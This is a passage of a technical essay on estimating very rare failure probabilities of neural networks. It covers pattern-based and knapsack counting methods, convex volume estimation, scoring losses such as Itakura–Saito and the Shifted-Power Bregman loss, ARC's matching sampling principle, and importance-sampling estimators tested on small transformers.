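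None of these draws require running the network. If the network fails on only some of the inputs with a trigger, the developers can run it on each input that would count and keep only the failures. If it fails on at least half of the inputs containing each pattern, the share that counts is at least 1/(2k), and 148,000 draws are enough for the 50 patterns. The result is the probability of a failure on an input with a listed trigger. This is a lower bound on the full failure probability, since the network may also fail on inputs without a listed trigger.

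Dworkin and colleagues show that the method works even when the bits are dependent, as long as one can compute each pattern's probability, draw an input given the pattern, and check whether an input contains it. If the first two steps are accurate only to within a factor, the estimate has that extra factor of error. All three steps are easy when the dependencies between the bits form a polytree. For dense two-layer networks of causes and effects, Dworkin and colleagues obtain only an additive approximation.

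Ordinary text has no such simple model. If a language model generates the test prompts, the probability that a prompt begins with a given phrase is the product of the phrase's token probabilities, and the model can then generate the rest of the prompt. Computing the probability of a phrase in the middle would require averaging over all the texts that could come before it.

Sometimes there are too many patterns to list, but a few account for nearly all of the probability. *Lecture Notes on an FPRAS for Network Unreliability* (Vigoda, 2010) describes Karger's scheme for the earlier example of a communication network whose links fail at random. Each pattern is a set of links whose joint failure splits the network. There can be exponentially many such sets, but when disconnection is rare, the small ones account for almost all of its probability, and there are few enough of these to list.

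### One threshold neuron

A threshold neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. If its n inputs are fair coin flips, the probability that it fires is the number of input combinations that make it fire, divided by 2^n. Counting these combinations is equivalent to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which are the subsets of n items whose total weight is at most some limit.

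For example, a neuron might fire when 3a − 2b + 4c ≥ 5, where a, b and c are independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1. Replacing a by 1 − a′ and c by 1 − c′ makes all the weights positive, and the condition becomes 3a′ + 2b + 4c′ ≤ 2. The replacement doesn't affect the probability because a fair coin flip stays fair when we swap heads and tails. Two of the eight settings satisfy the new condition, the one with all three variables at 0 and the one with only b at 1, so the neuron fires with probability 1/4.

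When the weights are whole numbers, a table can give the exact count. Its entry for item i and limit j is the number of subsets of the first i items that weigh at most j. Each entry is the sum of two earlier entries, one counting the subsets without item i and the other counting those with it. But the table has a column for every possible limit, so it becomes very large when the weights have many digits.

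*A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda, 2010) explains how Dyer avoided this in 2003. He scaled the weights so that the limit became a modest number such as n², rounded them down, and used the table to count the solutions of the rounded problem exactly. Rounding down makes items lighter, so every solution of the original problem is still counted, but some subsets that were over the limit are counted too.

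Rounding lowers each item's weight by at most 1/n² of the weight limit, and the total weight of a subset by at most 1/n of the limit. A subset that fits only because of the rounding therefore exceeds the limit by at most 1/n of it. The heaviest item in such a subset weighs more than 1/n of the limit, because the subset has at most n items and together they weigh more than the limit, so removing that item leaves a true solution. Each true solution can arise in this way from at most n subsets, so the rounded problem has at most n + 1 times as many solutions as the original.

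The rest of Dyer's method resembles Karp and Luby's. Random solutions of the rounded problem are easy to draw by tracing back through the table. The method estimates the share of these solutions that satisfy the true limit and multiplies it by the exact count for the rounded problem. This share is at least 1/(n+1). With 1,000 inputs, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method needs about 1.5 million draws and a table of a billion entries.

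The running time of Dyer's method does not depend on how rarely the neuron fires. If all thousand weights are equal and the neuron fires only when at least 900 inputs are 1, p is about 7×10^−162. Binomial coefficients give this number directly, but Dyer's method works just as well for unequal weights, which have no such formula.

*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (Gopalan, Klivans and Meka, 2010) gives a deterministic algorithm that reads the inputs one at a time and tracks the running total. Two totals can share one state if nearly the same fraction of the possible remaining inputs keeps each of them under the limit. Any positive fraction lies between 2^−n and 1, which limits the number of states. For n = 1,000, merging totals whose fractions differ by a factor of at most 1.0001 leaves at most about 7 million states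 per step. Even if these errors multiply over a thousand steps, the result is off by a factor of at most 1.0001^1000 ≈ 1.105. The algorithm builds the states from the last input backwards, so it already has the fractions it needs at each step.

The same algorithm works for independent inputs with unequal probabilities, and for any distribution that a small machine can generate one bit at a time, such as a Markov chain with few states. Stefankovic and colleagues independently found another deterministic scheme. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduces the deterministic running time to roughly n^2.4 for a fixed accuracy, and reports a running time of n^1.5 for a 2024 randomized algorithm.

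### Several neurons at once

If a failure means that at least one of k neurons fires, its probability is still easy to estimate. For each neuron, the knapsack algorithms can estimate how often it fires and sample inputs that make it fire, and checking whether a given input does so is trivial. Karp and Luby's method requires only these three operations, so it works for a thousand neurons with weights of any sign.

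Estimating the probability that all the neurons fire is much harder. In the network built earlier from a 3-SAT formula, each clause is a threshold condition on the input bits, and the output unit fires only if all of them hold. Guaranteeing relative error is therefore NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

Guaranteeing relative error can be hard with only two neurons if their weights can have many digits. Let one neuron fire when a weighted sum of the inputs is at least b, and the other when the same sum is at most b. Both fire only when the sum is exactly b. Deciding whether any input makes both fire is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

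This pair of neurons is hard only when the weights are large. With 8-bit weights and 1,000 inputs, each neuron's running total takes at most about 127,000 values. A table of all pairs of totals has about 1.6×10^10 entries per input, which is large but feasible, and it gives the exact answer. Each additional neuron multiplies the table's size by about 127,000.

Gopalan and colleagues give a deterministic scheme for k knapsack conditions whose weights are all positive. Swapping heads and tails for an input changes the sign of its weight in every neuron, so swaps can make all the weights of one neuron positive but cannot always do so for two neurons at once. The scheme's running time is (n/r)^O(k²), which is polynomial for fixed k but grows very quickly with k. For ten conditions, the exponent is on the order of a hundred.

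The approach turns an additive guarantee into a relative one. Merging totals no longer works directly, since two pairs of totals may have no natural order. Instead, the approach uses a result of Dyer's to construct a different input distribution, under which the solutions have a probability of at least one over a polynomial. An additive estimate with a somewhat smaller tolerance is then also a good relative estimate, and it can be converted back to the original distribution.

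When the number of conditions grows with the number of inputs, positive weights are not enough to guarantee relative error efficiently. Substituting a′ = 1 − a and b′ = 1 − b turns the clause (a or b) into a′ + b′ ≤ 1, so any monotone formula with two variables per clause is a set of knapsack conditions with weights of 0 and 1. Roth's hardness result applies to these formulas. The tractable cases in the literature therefore have a fixed number of neurons with compatible signs or low-precision weights. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024), the source of the n^1.5 algorithm, lists extending its techniques to several conditions as an open problem.

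Relative error is also easier to guarantee for the volume of a union of bodies than for the volume of an intersection. Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, extend Karp and Luby's method to unions of bodies, provided that one can measure each body, draw points from it, and test whether a point lies inside. They prove that, unless NP = BPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the volume of the intersection of certain simple bodies in d dimensions to within a factor of 2^(d^0.99). An additive estimate of the intersection's volume is still easy to obtain.

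### The volume of a convex body

A body is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In high dimensions, even a simple convex body can fill a vanishingly small fraction of any box drawn around it. Random points in the box then almost never land in the body, just as random sampling almost never finds a rare failure. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found the first efficient method for estimating the volume of a convex body, and *Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) describes and improves it.

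Suppose the convex body K contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius R with the same centre. The method intersects K with a series of growing balls, each with twice the volume of the one before. The first intersection is the unit ball, whose volume we know, and the last is K. Because K is convex, shrinking any intersection by a factor of 2^(1/n) in every direction puts it inside the previous one, so it has at most twice the previous one's volume. The ratio of the smaller volume to the larger is therefore at least one half, and random points from the larger intersection are enough to estimate it. Dividing the volume of the unit ball by the product of these ratios gives the volume of K.

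In 100 dimensions with R = 10, K may have up to 10^100 times the volume of the unit ball, but 333 stages are enough to get from one to the other. If the points were independent, 133,000 per stage, or 44 million in total, would keep the standard deviation of the final estimate at about 5% of the true value. Points drawn uniformly from K might land in the unit ball only once in 10^100 tries.

The difficulty is drawing the points. The method uses a random walk that repeatedly proposes a small random step and takes it only if the new point is still inside the body. After enough steps the walk "mixes", meaning that its position is distributed almost uniformly and hardly depends on where it started. In a region shaped like two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, mixing can take an extremely large number of steps, and until then the sampled points come from only one room. The proof relies on the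 fact that convex bodies have no such bottlenecks.

Sharp corners can still trap a walk. Cousins and Vempala avoid this by starting each stage from points left over from the previous one, which are already close to the right distribution. Each stage therefore depends on the ones before it. If the walk fails to mix at any stage, that stage's ratio may be wrong by a large factor. The error carries through to the final product and may not be visible in the output.

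Their own method replaces the growing balls with bell-shaped distributions that start narrow and gradually widen. The number of membership tests it needs grows roughly as n³, compared with n^23 for the original algorithm. "Cheaply" here means in polynomial time, which can still be impractical. The algorithm as stated prescribes about 10^16 × n² × ln(1/ν) steps of the walk, where ν is an accuracy setting. At n = 100 and r = 0.1 that comes to about 10^22 steps. The proof shows that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the dimension, but the constants are too large for anyone to run the algorithm as stated.

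Cousins and Vempala also estimate the probability that a point with normally distributed coordinates lands in a convex set that contains the unit ball around the mean. The set can be an intersection of any number of threshold conditions with weights of any sign, as long as each boundary is at least distance 1 from the mean. The probability can be as low as about 2×10^−80 in 100 dimensions. Conditions of this kind are NP-hard to handle when the inputs are bits, so the difficulty depends on the input distribution as well as the neurons. The theorem usually does not apply to a set of rare failures, because such a set usually lies away from the mean.

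The volume method also gives a relative guarantee for very small ReLU networks whose inputs are uniform over a box. Once we fix which ReLU units are active, the network is linear, and the inputs that produce this pattern and fail form a convex polytope. With ten ReLU units there are at most 1,024 such polytopes. They overlap only at their edges, so their volumes add up, and if each volume estimate is within a factor c, so is their sum. With 401 units, there can be as many as 5×10^120 patterns to check.

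Some departures from convexity are tolerable. Bringmann and Friedrich cite an algorithm for sampling points from star-shaped bodies, which have a central part (the kernel) with a straight line of sight to every other point. The computation it needs grows as 1/η³, where η is the kernel's share of the volume, so it becomes impractical for bodies with long thin arms.

### What a trained network would have to satisfy

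All three methods start from a quantity that one can compute exactly, or nearly so, and then estimate shares that are never very small.

| Problem | Known quantity | Shares to estimate | Source of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of k patterns | Sum of the patterns' probabilities | One, at least 1/k | Fix the pattern's bits and draw the rest |
| One neuron with n inputs | Solutions of the rounded problem | One, at least 1/(n+1) | Trace back through the table |
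| Convex body in n dimensions | Volume of the unit ball | About n log₂ R, each at least 1/2 | A random walk that mixes at every stage |

For patterns and neurons, one can sample directly from the rare event or from a slightly larger set. For a convex body, one reaches the rare event through a chain of stages, each of moderate probability.

Nobody has shown that we can sample directly from the failures of large trained networks. The knapsack algorithms apply to a first-layer neuron whose inputs are independent bits, but the inputs to a neuron in a later layer depend on each other in complicated ways. Karp and Luby's method covers known triggers but not the remaining failures, which are usually the reason for testing.

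Linked stages look more promising, because developers can often construct them. They require a graded score, such as the margin between the logits of a harmful token and a harmless one, and a series of rising thresholds that each keep about a tenth of the inputs that passed the previous threshold. Nine stages reach p = 10^−9. If the draws within each stage were independent, about 290,000 draws in total would give an estimate with a standard deviation of 5% of p, compared with 4×10^11 runs for plain sampling. Adaptive splitting applies this idea to neural networks.

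For trained networks, there is no proof that a random walk mixes at every stage. The theorem about convex bodies does not apply, because a trained network's failures may lie in many separate regions and text inputs are discrete. Some networks have no useful stages. For example, the network that compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored string does not indicate how close an input is to a match, so any score based on its output has no values between "no match" and "match". Guaranteeing relative error is NP-hard in general, so a proof for trained networks would have to use some property that training produces and that arbitrary networks lack.

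Counting with a satisfiability solver requires neither condition, but the solver can take a long time because the problem is hard. In the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, the number of solver calls grows only as log n.

Research on estimators that read the weights has concentrated on random networks. In addition to its estimator for one-layer networks, ARC believed in 2025 that it had one for the average output of deep networks with random weights. This estimator, too, is meant only to match sampling. ARC had no solution for a single layer with learned weights, and it did not know whether an estimator would need an explanation built up during training.

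## How estimates are scored, and which error each score measures

Nobody has proved a relative-error guarantee for large trained networks, so researchers test their estimators on small networks whose failure probabilities they have already measured with a very large number of runs. To compare estimators, they use a loss function, which turns an estimate v and the true probability p into a penalty, and average the penalty over many cases. Some loss functions depend on the difference between v and p and so measure additive error, while others depend on their ratio and measure relative error.

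### Three loss functions

The simplest loss is the squared error, (v − p)². A second is the squared error of logarithms, (ln v − ln p)². Wu and Hilton mainly use a third, the Itakura–Saito loss:

ln(v/p) + p/v − 1.

It is 0 when v = p and positive otherwise. For the earlier network with p = 10^−8, the losses are as follows.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error of logarithms | Itakura–Saito loss |
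|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 (ten times too low) | 8.1×10^−17 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 10^−7 (ten times too high) | 8.1×10^−15 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.0×10^−16 | infinite | infinite |

Under squared error, the loss for the overestimate is a hundred times the loss for the underestimate. An estimate of 0 scores only slightly worse than the underestimate, even though users of this network would see ten failures a day. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, so an estimate ten times too high has about the same loss as one 3.7 times too low.

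When squared error is averaged over events of different rarity, the result also mostly reflects the most common events. A tenfold underestimate of p = 10^−5 has 10^8 times the squared error of a tenfold underestimate of p = 10^−9. Wu and Hilton wanted accuracy over a wide range of probabilities, so they chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate v. In their example, where p is 10^−100 and v is 10^−10, the squared error is only 10^−20 but the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton on this research, describes the loss as a little like mean squared error but more appropriate for very small probabilities.

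Keeping the squared error below ε² is the same as keeping the additive error below ε, and plain sampling can do this with the same number of runs for every network. But an estimate whose Itakura–Saito loss is at most B lies within a factor of e^(B+1) of the true probability p. An estimator that kept this loss below a fixed limit on every network would therefore always be within a fixed factor of p, and if it were also fast, it could be used to decide satisfiability.

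### Proper scoring rules

Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of logarithms, but they prefer the Itakura–Saito loss because it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who is unsure of p minimizes their expected loss by reporting the average of the values they consider possible.

Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 10^−8 or 10^−6. At a billion queries a day, that means 10 or 1,000 failures, or 505 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 5.05×10^−7. The expected Itakura–Saito loss of an estimate v is ln v + (average of p)/v plus a term that doesn't depend on v, and it is lowest when v equals this average. The expected squared error of logarithms is lowest at the geometric mean, 10^−7, which corresponds to 100 failures a day. Squared error in p is also a proper scoring rule, so propriety alone doesn't determine whether a loss measures additive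 or relative error.

A proper scoring rule also lets testers compare two estimators without knowing p. The ln p term is the same for both, so it cancels, and testers can replace p in p/v with the share of failures in fresh random runs. The comparison is then correct on average. But if a million fresh runs contain no failure, the share is 0 and only ln v remains, so the lower estimate scores better even if it is less accurate. The comparison becomes reliable only after enough runs to observe a fair number of failures, and the number of runs needed is again proportional to 1/p.

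### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, combine squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss into one family of proper scoring rules. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss adds up a cost over all the probabilities t between the true value and the estimate. The cost at t is its distance from p multiplied by a weight, (t + s)^−α:

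loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + s)^−α dt, from t = p to t = v.

The exponent α controls how quickly the weight grows as t approaches 0. The shift s, which Parulekar and Liu write as ε, keeps the weight finite at t = 0.

Suppose first that s = 0. With α = 0, all values of t have the same weight and the loss is (v − p)²/2, half the squared error. With α = 2, the integrand is 1/t − p/t², and the integral is the Itakura–Saito loss. A larger α puts more weight on small values of t, which increases the penalty on underestimates relative to overestimates.

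For a given ratio v/p, the loss is proportional to p^(2−α). Parulekar and Liu cancel this factor by multiplying each loss by p^(α−2) before averaging, so a tenfold error gives the same weighted loss at every p. The table shows the results without a shift.

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.405 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 | infinite |
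| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | infinite |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | infinite |

At α = 3/2, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor m receive the same penalty. Substituting t = pu for overestimates and t = p/u for underestimates gives integrals from u = 1 to u = m of (u − 1)u^−α and (u − 1)u^(α−3), respectively. These are identical when −α = α − 3. For any larger α, the underestimate receives the larger penalty, and the gap widens as m grows. At α = 2, the penalty for an underestimate is 1.6 times that for an overestimate when m = 2, and 168 times when m = 1,000.

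The choice of α can change which estimator scores best. In two of the three models that Parulekar and Liu tested, the two best estimators swapped places when the same estimates were scored with α = 2 instead of α = 1.5. They suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. They also offer an optional weight of p^−γ. At γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much in the average.

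For α of 1 or more, an estimate of 0 has infinite loss unless s is positive. Using the shift is equivalent to adding s to both the estimate and the true probability before computing the unshifted loss. In their experiments with α = 2, Parulekar and Liu set s to 3.3×10^−13. An estimate of 0 for p = 10^−8 then has a loss of about 30,000, the same as an estimate 30,000 times too low without the shift. They also give a rule of thumb for choosing s, which is to divide the smallest p by 100 times the largest error factor of interest. For probabilities down to 10^−9 and errors up to a factor of 1,000, this gives s = 10^−14, and the same estimate of 0 has a loss of about a million. The average loss of an estimator that often returns 0 therefore depends mainly on s.

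If p is far above s, the shift hardly matters unless the estimate is extremely low, and the loss measures relative error. If both p and v are far below s, the weight is nearly constant, so the loss behaves like squared error. The shift thus acts much like the floor τ in a floor guarantee. At α = 2, an estimator can keep the shifted loss small on every network without distinguishing p = 0 from a p far below s. The shift also moves the value of α at which underestimates become penalized more heavily to slightly above 3/2, and Parulekar and Liu derive how small s must be to keep this effect negligible.

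### Calibration and the need for true probabilities

Wu and Hilton deal with zero estimates by calibrating all estimates before scoring them. They estimate how often a small language model's top choice for the next token is a given token, and for most combinations of model and input distribution they test 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They replace each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c for each method and input distribution to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss. They fit these constants on all tokens but one, score that one, and repeat for every token, so that no token is scored with constants fitted to it.

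The constant b ensures that no estimate is 0, while a and c can remove systematic errors. If an estimator's estimates were all exactly a thousand times too low, calibration would make them perfect. After calibration, an estimator that always returned 0 would do as well as the best single constant, whose average loss is 2.5 to 2.6 in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Without calibration, an estimator that was always ten times too low would have a loss of 6.7. The calibrated loss therefore measures how well the corrected estimates predict p, which can differ greatly from how close the raw estimates are to p.

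Parulekar and Liu object that this correction requires the true probabilities, which are what developers want to estimate. Developers could fit the constants on more common outputs, whose probabilities they can measure by sampling, but they would have to assume that the same correction works for much rarer ones.

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss scores the raw estimates, but testers still need the true probabilities to compute each loss, choose s, and calculate the weights for the average. They can therefore use it only on events whose probabilities somebody has already measured by brute force.

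Those measurements also contain errors. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each distribution, and Parulekar and Liu reuse the results. An event with p = 10^−9 occurs only about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. The relative standard error is 15% at 10^−8 and 5% at 10^−7. Giving rare events extra weight therefore gives extra weight to the least reliable measurements. When Parulekar and Liu left out events with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, some of the close comparisons between estimators changed.

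This approach becomes impractical for much smaller probabilities, because measuring p = 10^−12 with a standard error of 10% of p would take 10^14 runs. Testers could instead build networks with a planted trigger of known probability, but an estimator that works on such networks may not work on trained ones.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC evaluates estimators by their squared error too, but compares it with the error that sampling would have after the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every network architecture, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling when it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. In the time of about 1/ε² runs, the estimator must return an estimate v that satisfies

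(v − μ)² ≤ ε² × Var[output],

where μ is the network's average output, which equals p if the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For p = 10^−8 and a million runs, ε² is 10^−6 and the variance is almost exactly 10^−8. The squared error may be as large as 10^−14, which allows an additive error of 10^−7, or ten times p. An estimate of 0 is off by 10^−8, so it passes. It also passes for every other network whose p is below about ε². Reducing the allowed error to half of p would take 4×10^8 runs.

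The principle is compatible with the NP-hardness of relative error because it doesn't require an estimator to distinguish very small probabilities from 0 quickly. For the network built from a formula on n variables, p is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^−n otherwise. If p = 0, the variance is also 0 and the estimate must be 0. If the formula has one solution, 0 is an acceptable estimate until 1/ε² reaches about 2^n, when the estimator has enough time to run the network on every input. The principle also assumes only that a suitable explanation exists, and for a satisfiable formula the explanation could include a solution that nobody knows how to find.

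### Why ARC expects gains on structured networks

Sampling meets this standard on average. ARC's principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs that the estimator tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, unless it has a structural reason to think the other inputs behave the same way.

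ARC argues that such an estimator can match sampling, starting from the example of a Boolean circuit on 100 bits whose average output seems to be 0.5 but is really 0.49. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC reasons that a difference too large to be chance must have a structural cause, which an explanation can describe. For example, two parts of the circuit may share an input. In the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)", treating the two parts in parentheses as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because b appears in both.

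The output might instead depend on only ten of the hundred bits and be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator that varies only those ten bits can find the exact answer in 1,024 runs by trying every combination. With only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and use an average of 0.5 for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Because the advantage can be this small at some values of ε, ARC asks only that estimators match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on networks with more structure, like its earlier example of a failure that requires three independent rare conditions.

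The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't show that matching sampling on every network leads to large gains on trained ones. That step depends on the estimator being mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Hilton says ARC can decide most cases with some confidence but cannot yet give a definition that others could check. He also says ARC has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers, because a trained model has a lot of structure and the estimator would have to find and use all of it.

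### Averaging over contexts

An explanation could satisfy the conditions so far by stating the network's average output, which the estimator would then repeat. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the explanation cannot depend on c. The explanation's length can be at most proportional to the number of parameters, so it cannot list a separate answer for each of the 2^100 possible values of a 100-bit context.

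ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts c, because it considers accuracy for every c too much to ask. A network could treat c as a computer program and run it on x, and an estimator that was accurate for every c would then have to analyse any program without an explanation of it.

For rare failures, however, averaging over contexts makes the standard looser. Suppose the network fails half the time in one context out of a thousand and with probability 10^−8 in all the others. With a million runs, the standard allows an average squared error of up to 2.5×10^−10, almost entirely because of the contexts where failures are common. An estimator that was exact in those contexts could be off by 1.6×10^−5 in the others, about 1,600 times the true failure probability, and still meet the standard.

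### Finding the explanation

Developers also need a way to find the explanation. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, which an estimator may be unable to detect efficiently unless the explanation describes it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, "train and explain", in which another algorithm observes the training process and builds the explanation alongside the network, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would be well worth doubling the cost of training.

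This would help with the earlier network that compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored string. An algorithm that observed the network's construction could record the seed that produced the string, and that seed proves that p is above zero. An auditor who received only the finished network would not have the seed.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the principle has since given the organization many concrete technical problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses one of them, for feed-forward networks with random weights. The paper leaves open whether an estimator can match sampling on narrow networks as ε approaches 0 while the width stays fixed. This question matters for rare failures because at p = 10^−8 an estimate of 0 satisfies ARC's standard until ε falls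 below about 10^−4. The paper also predicts that estimators for trained networks will need access to the training process.

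## What current estimators achieve on trained networks

Researchers have tested estimators on trained language models with failure probabilities down to about 10^−9. The better estimators need far fewer runs than plain sampling and often come within a factor of about ten of the measured probability. These figures are empirical, and most of the estimators give no useful upper bound on p.

### Importance sampling and logit extrapolation

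Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on one-, two- and four-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A failure occurs when the model's top choice is a given target token. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, with each token drawn independently, and come from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and fragments of Python code. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times per target. If the failure probability is 10^−6, a plain random sample of 65,000 inputs has a 94% chance of containing no failure.

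Two of the estimators use importance sampling. It draws inputs from a second distribution Q, under which failures are more common, and counts each failure with the weight D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The average value of a draw is then

Σ Q(x) × D(x)/Q(x) × C(M(x)) = p,

where the sum runs over all inputs x. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p, as long as Q gives some probability to every failing input that D can produce. For the earlier network that fails on one pattern of 27 fair bits, Q could set 20 of those bits to their correct values. One draw in 128 then fails, each failure has weight 2^−20, and 10,000 draws give p = 2^−27 with a standard error of about 11%.

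Wu and Hilton's methods have to find a good Q without knowing any pattern in advance. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts with Q = D and draws a batch of 256 inputs. For each position and possible token, it uses the gradient of the target's logit to compute a linear estimate s of how much that token would raise the logit. It then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where T controls how far Q moves from D, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It repeats this for 256 batches, using a running average of s, and averages the probability estimates from all of them. Because ITGIS picks each token independently, it cannot represent a condition such as "the last two tokens are the same".

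Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. It samples them from a distribution Q(x) proportional to D(x) × exp(target logit/T), using a random walk that changes one token at a time. The method uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, then accepts or rejects each one so that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to Q. It runs 32 walks in parallel, discards the first 1,024 steps of each and uses the next 2,048. It also uses these walks to estimate the constant that makes Q add up to 1, so its probability estimate is only approximately unbiased.

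The other two estimators extrapolate from random inputs instead of searching for failing ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and records the final activations, the vectors from which the model computes its logits. It rescales each vector, then splits it into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. The rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated, and QLD treats them as independent. It combines every first part with every remainder, which gives n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the target token the top choice. Sorting the first parts lets QLD count them without checking every pair. The simpler Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates the probability from its tail.

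The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions, after the calibration described earlier. The constant is the best single estimate for all targets and stands in for plain sampling.

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
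| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best for every model size. ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. When Wu and Hilton instead calibrated and scored the same estimates by squared error of logarithms, the root-mean-square error of MHIS on the four-layer model was a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant. Losses also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on a prompt made of short letter-and-word pairs, but 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where the constant had 2.48.

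QLD saves the most runs when the two parts contribute equally to the failure. It then needs about 1/√p runs, or about 32,000 at p = 10^−9. If the failure depends on only one part, it needs about 1/p runs, like plain sampling. Its main problem is that the two parts are not really independent, which more runs do not fix. Because of this, its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling when Wu and Hilton gave it many more than 65,536 runs.

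Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in methods like QLD, because importance sampling cannot produce a positive estimate until it finds a failing input. They give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for the probability of that output. Both this estimate and QLD's estimates rely on assumptions and have no error bounds.

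### Why an unbiased estimate can be unreliable

Importance sampling has the best formal property of the four, since ITGIS is exactly unbiased before calibration. But unbiased means only that the errors cancel on average. Suppose a network has two kinds of failure. The first kind has total probability 10^−8 under D, and the search finds these failures easily. The second kind is a trigger phrase that has probability 10^−7 under D, but the search visits it only once in 10^6 draws.

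With 10^4 draws, the search misses the trigger with probability (1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 99%. If half of the draws are failures of the first kind, each with weight 2×10^−8, the estimate is 10^−8 and its standard error is 10^−10, or 1%. The true failure probability is 1.1×10^−7, which is 11 times the estimate. Nothing in the sample reveals the problem, because the standard error depends only on the weights of the draws.

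In the remaining 1% of cases, the search nearly always hits the trigger exactly once. That draw has weight 10^−7/10^−6 = 0.1 and adds 0.1/10^4 = 10^−5 to the estimate, making it about 91 times too high. Averaged over all runs, the trigger contributes 1% × 10^−5 = 10^−7, which is its true probability. The estimator is unbiased, but no run comes within a factor of ten of p. The search would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once.

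An unbiased estimate does give a lower bound on p, provided it is never negative. By Markov's inequality, which the derivation of Hoeffding's bound also used, such an estimate V reaches the level p/δ with probability at most p divided by p/δ, or δ. Therefore

Pr[ p > δV ] ≥ 1 − δ.

An estimate of 10^−8 gives a 95% lower bound on p of 5×10^−10. Ten independent estimates give a much tighter bound. The chance that all ten are at least 1.35p is at most 1.35^−10, or about 5%, so the smallest of them divided by 1.35 is also a 95% lower bound. In this example, that bound would usually be about 7×10^−9.

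No such inequality gives an upper bound on p. An estimator that returns 100p with probability 1% and 0 otherwise is unbiased for every p up to 0.01, but it returns 0 in 99% of runs whatever p is. An unbiased estimate is like a witness in this respect, since a witness proves that p is above zero but not that it is small. Developers who want to show that a network is safe enough to release need an upper bound.

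Importance sampling could give an upper confidence limit on p if the largest weight W that any failing input can have were known. If n draws contain no failure, p is at most about 3W/n with 95% confidence. With W = 0.1 and 10^4 draws, the limit is 3×10^−5, a tenth of the limit from the same number of plain samples. But the failing input with the largest weight may be one that nobody has found, as with the trigger in the example.

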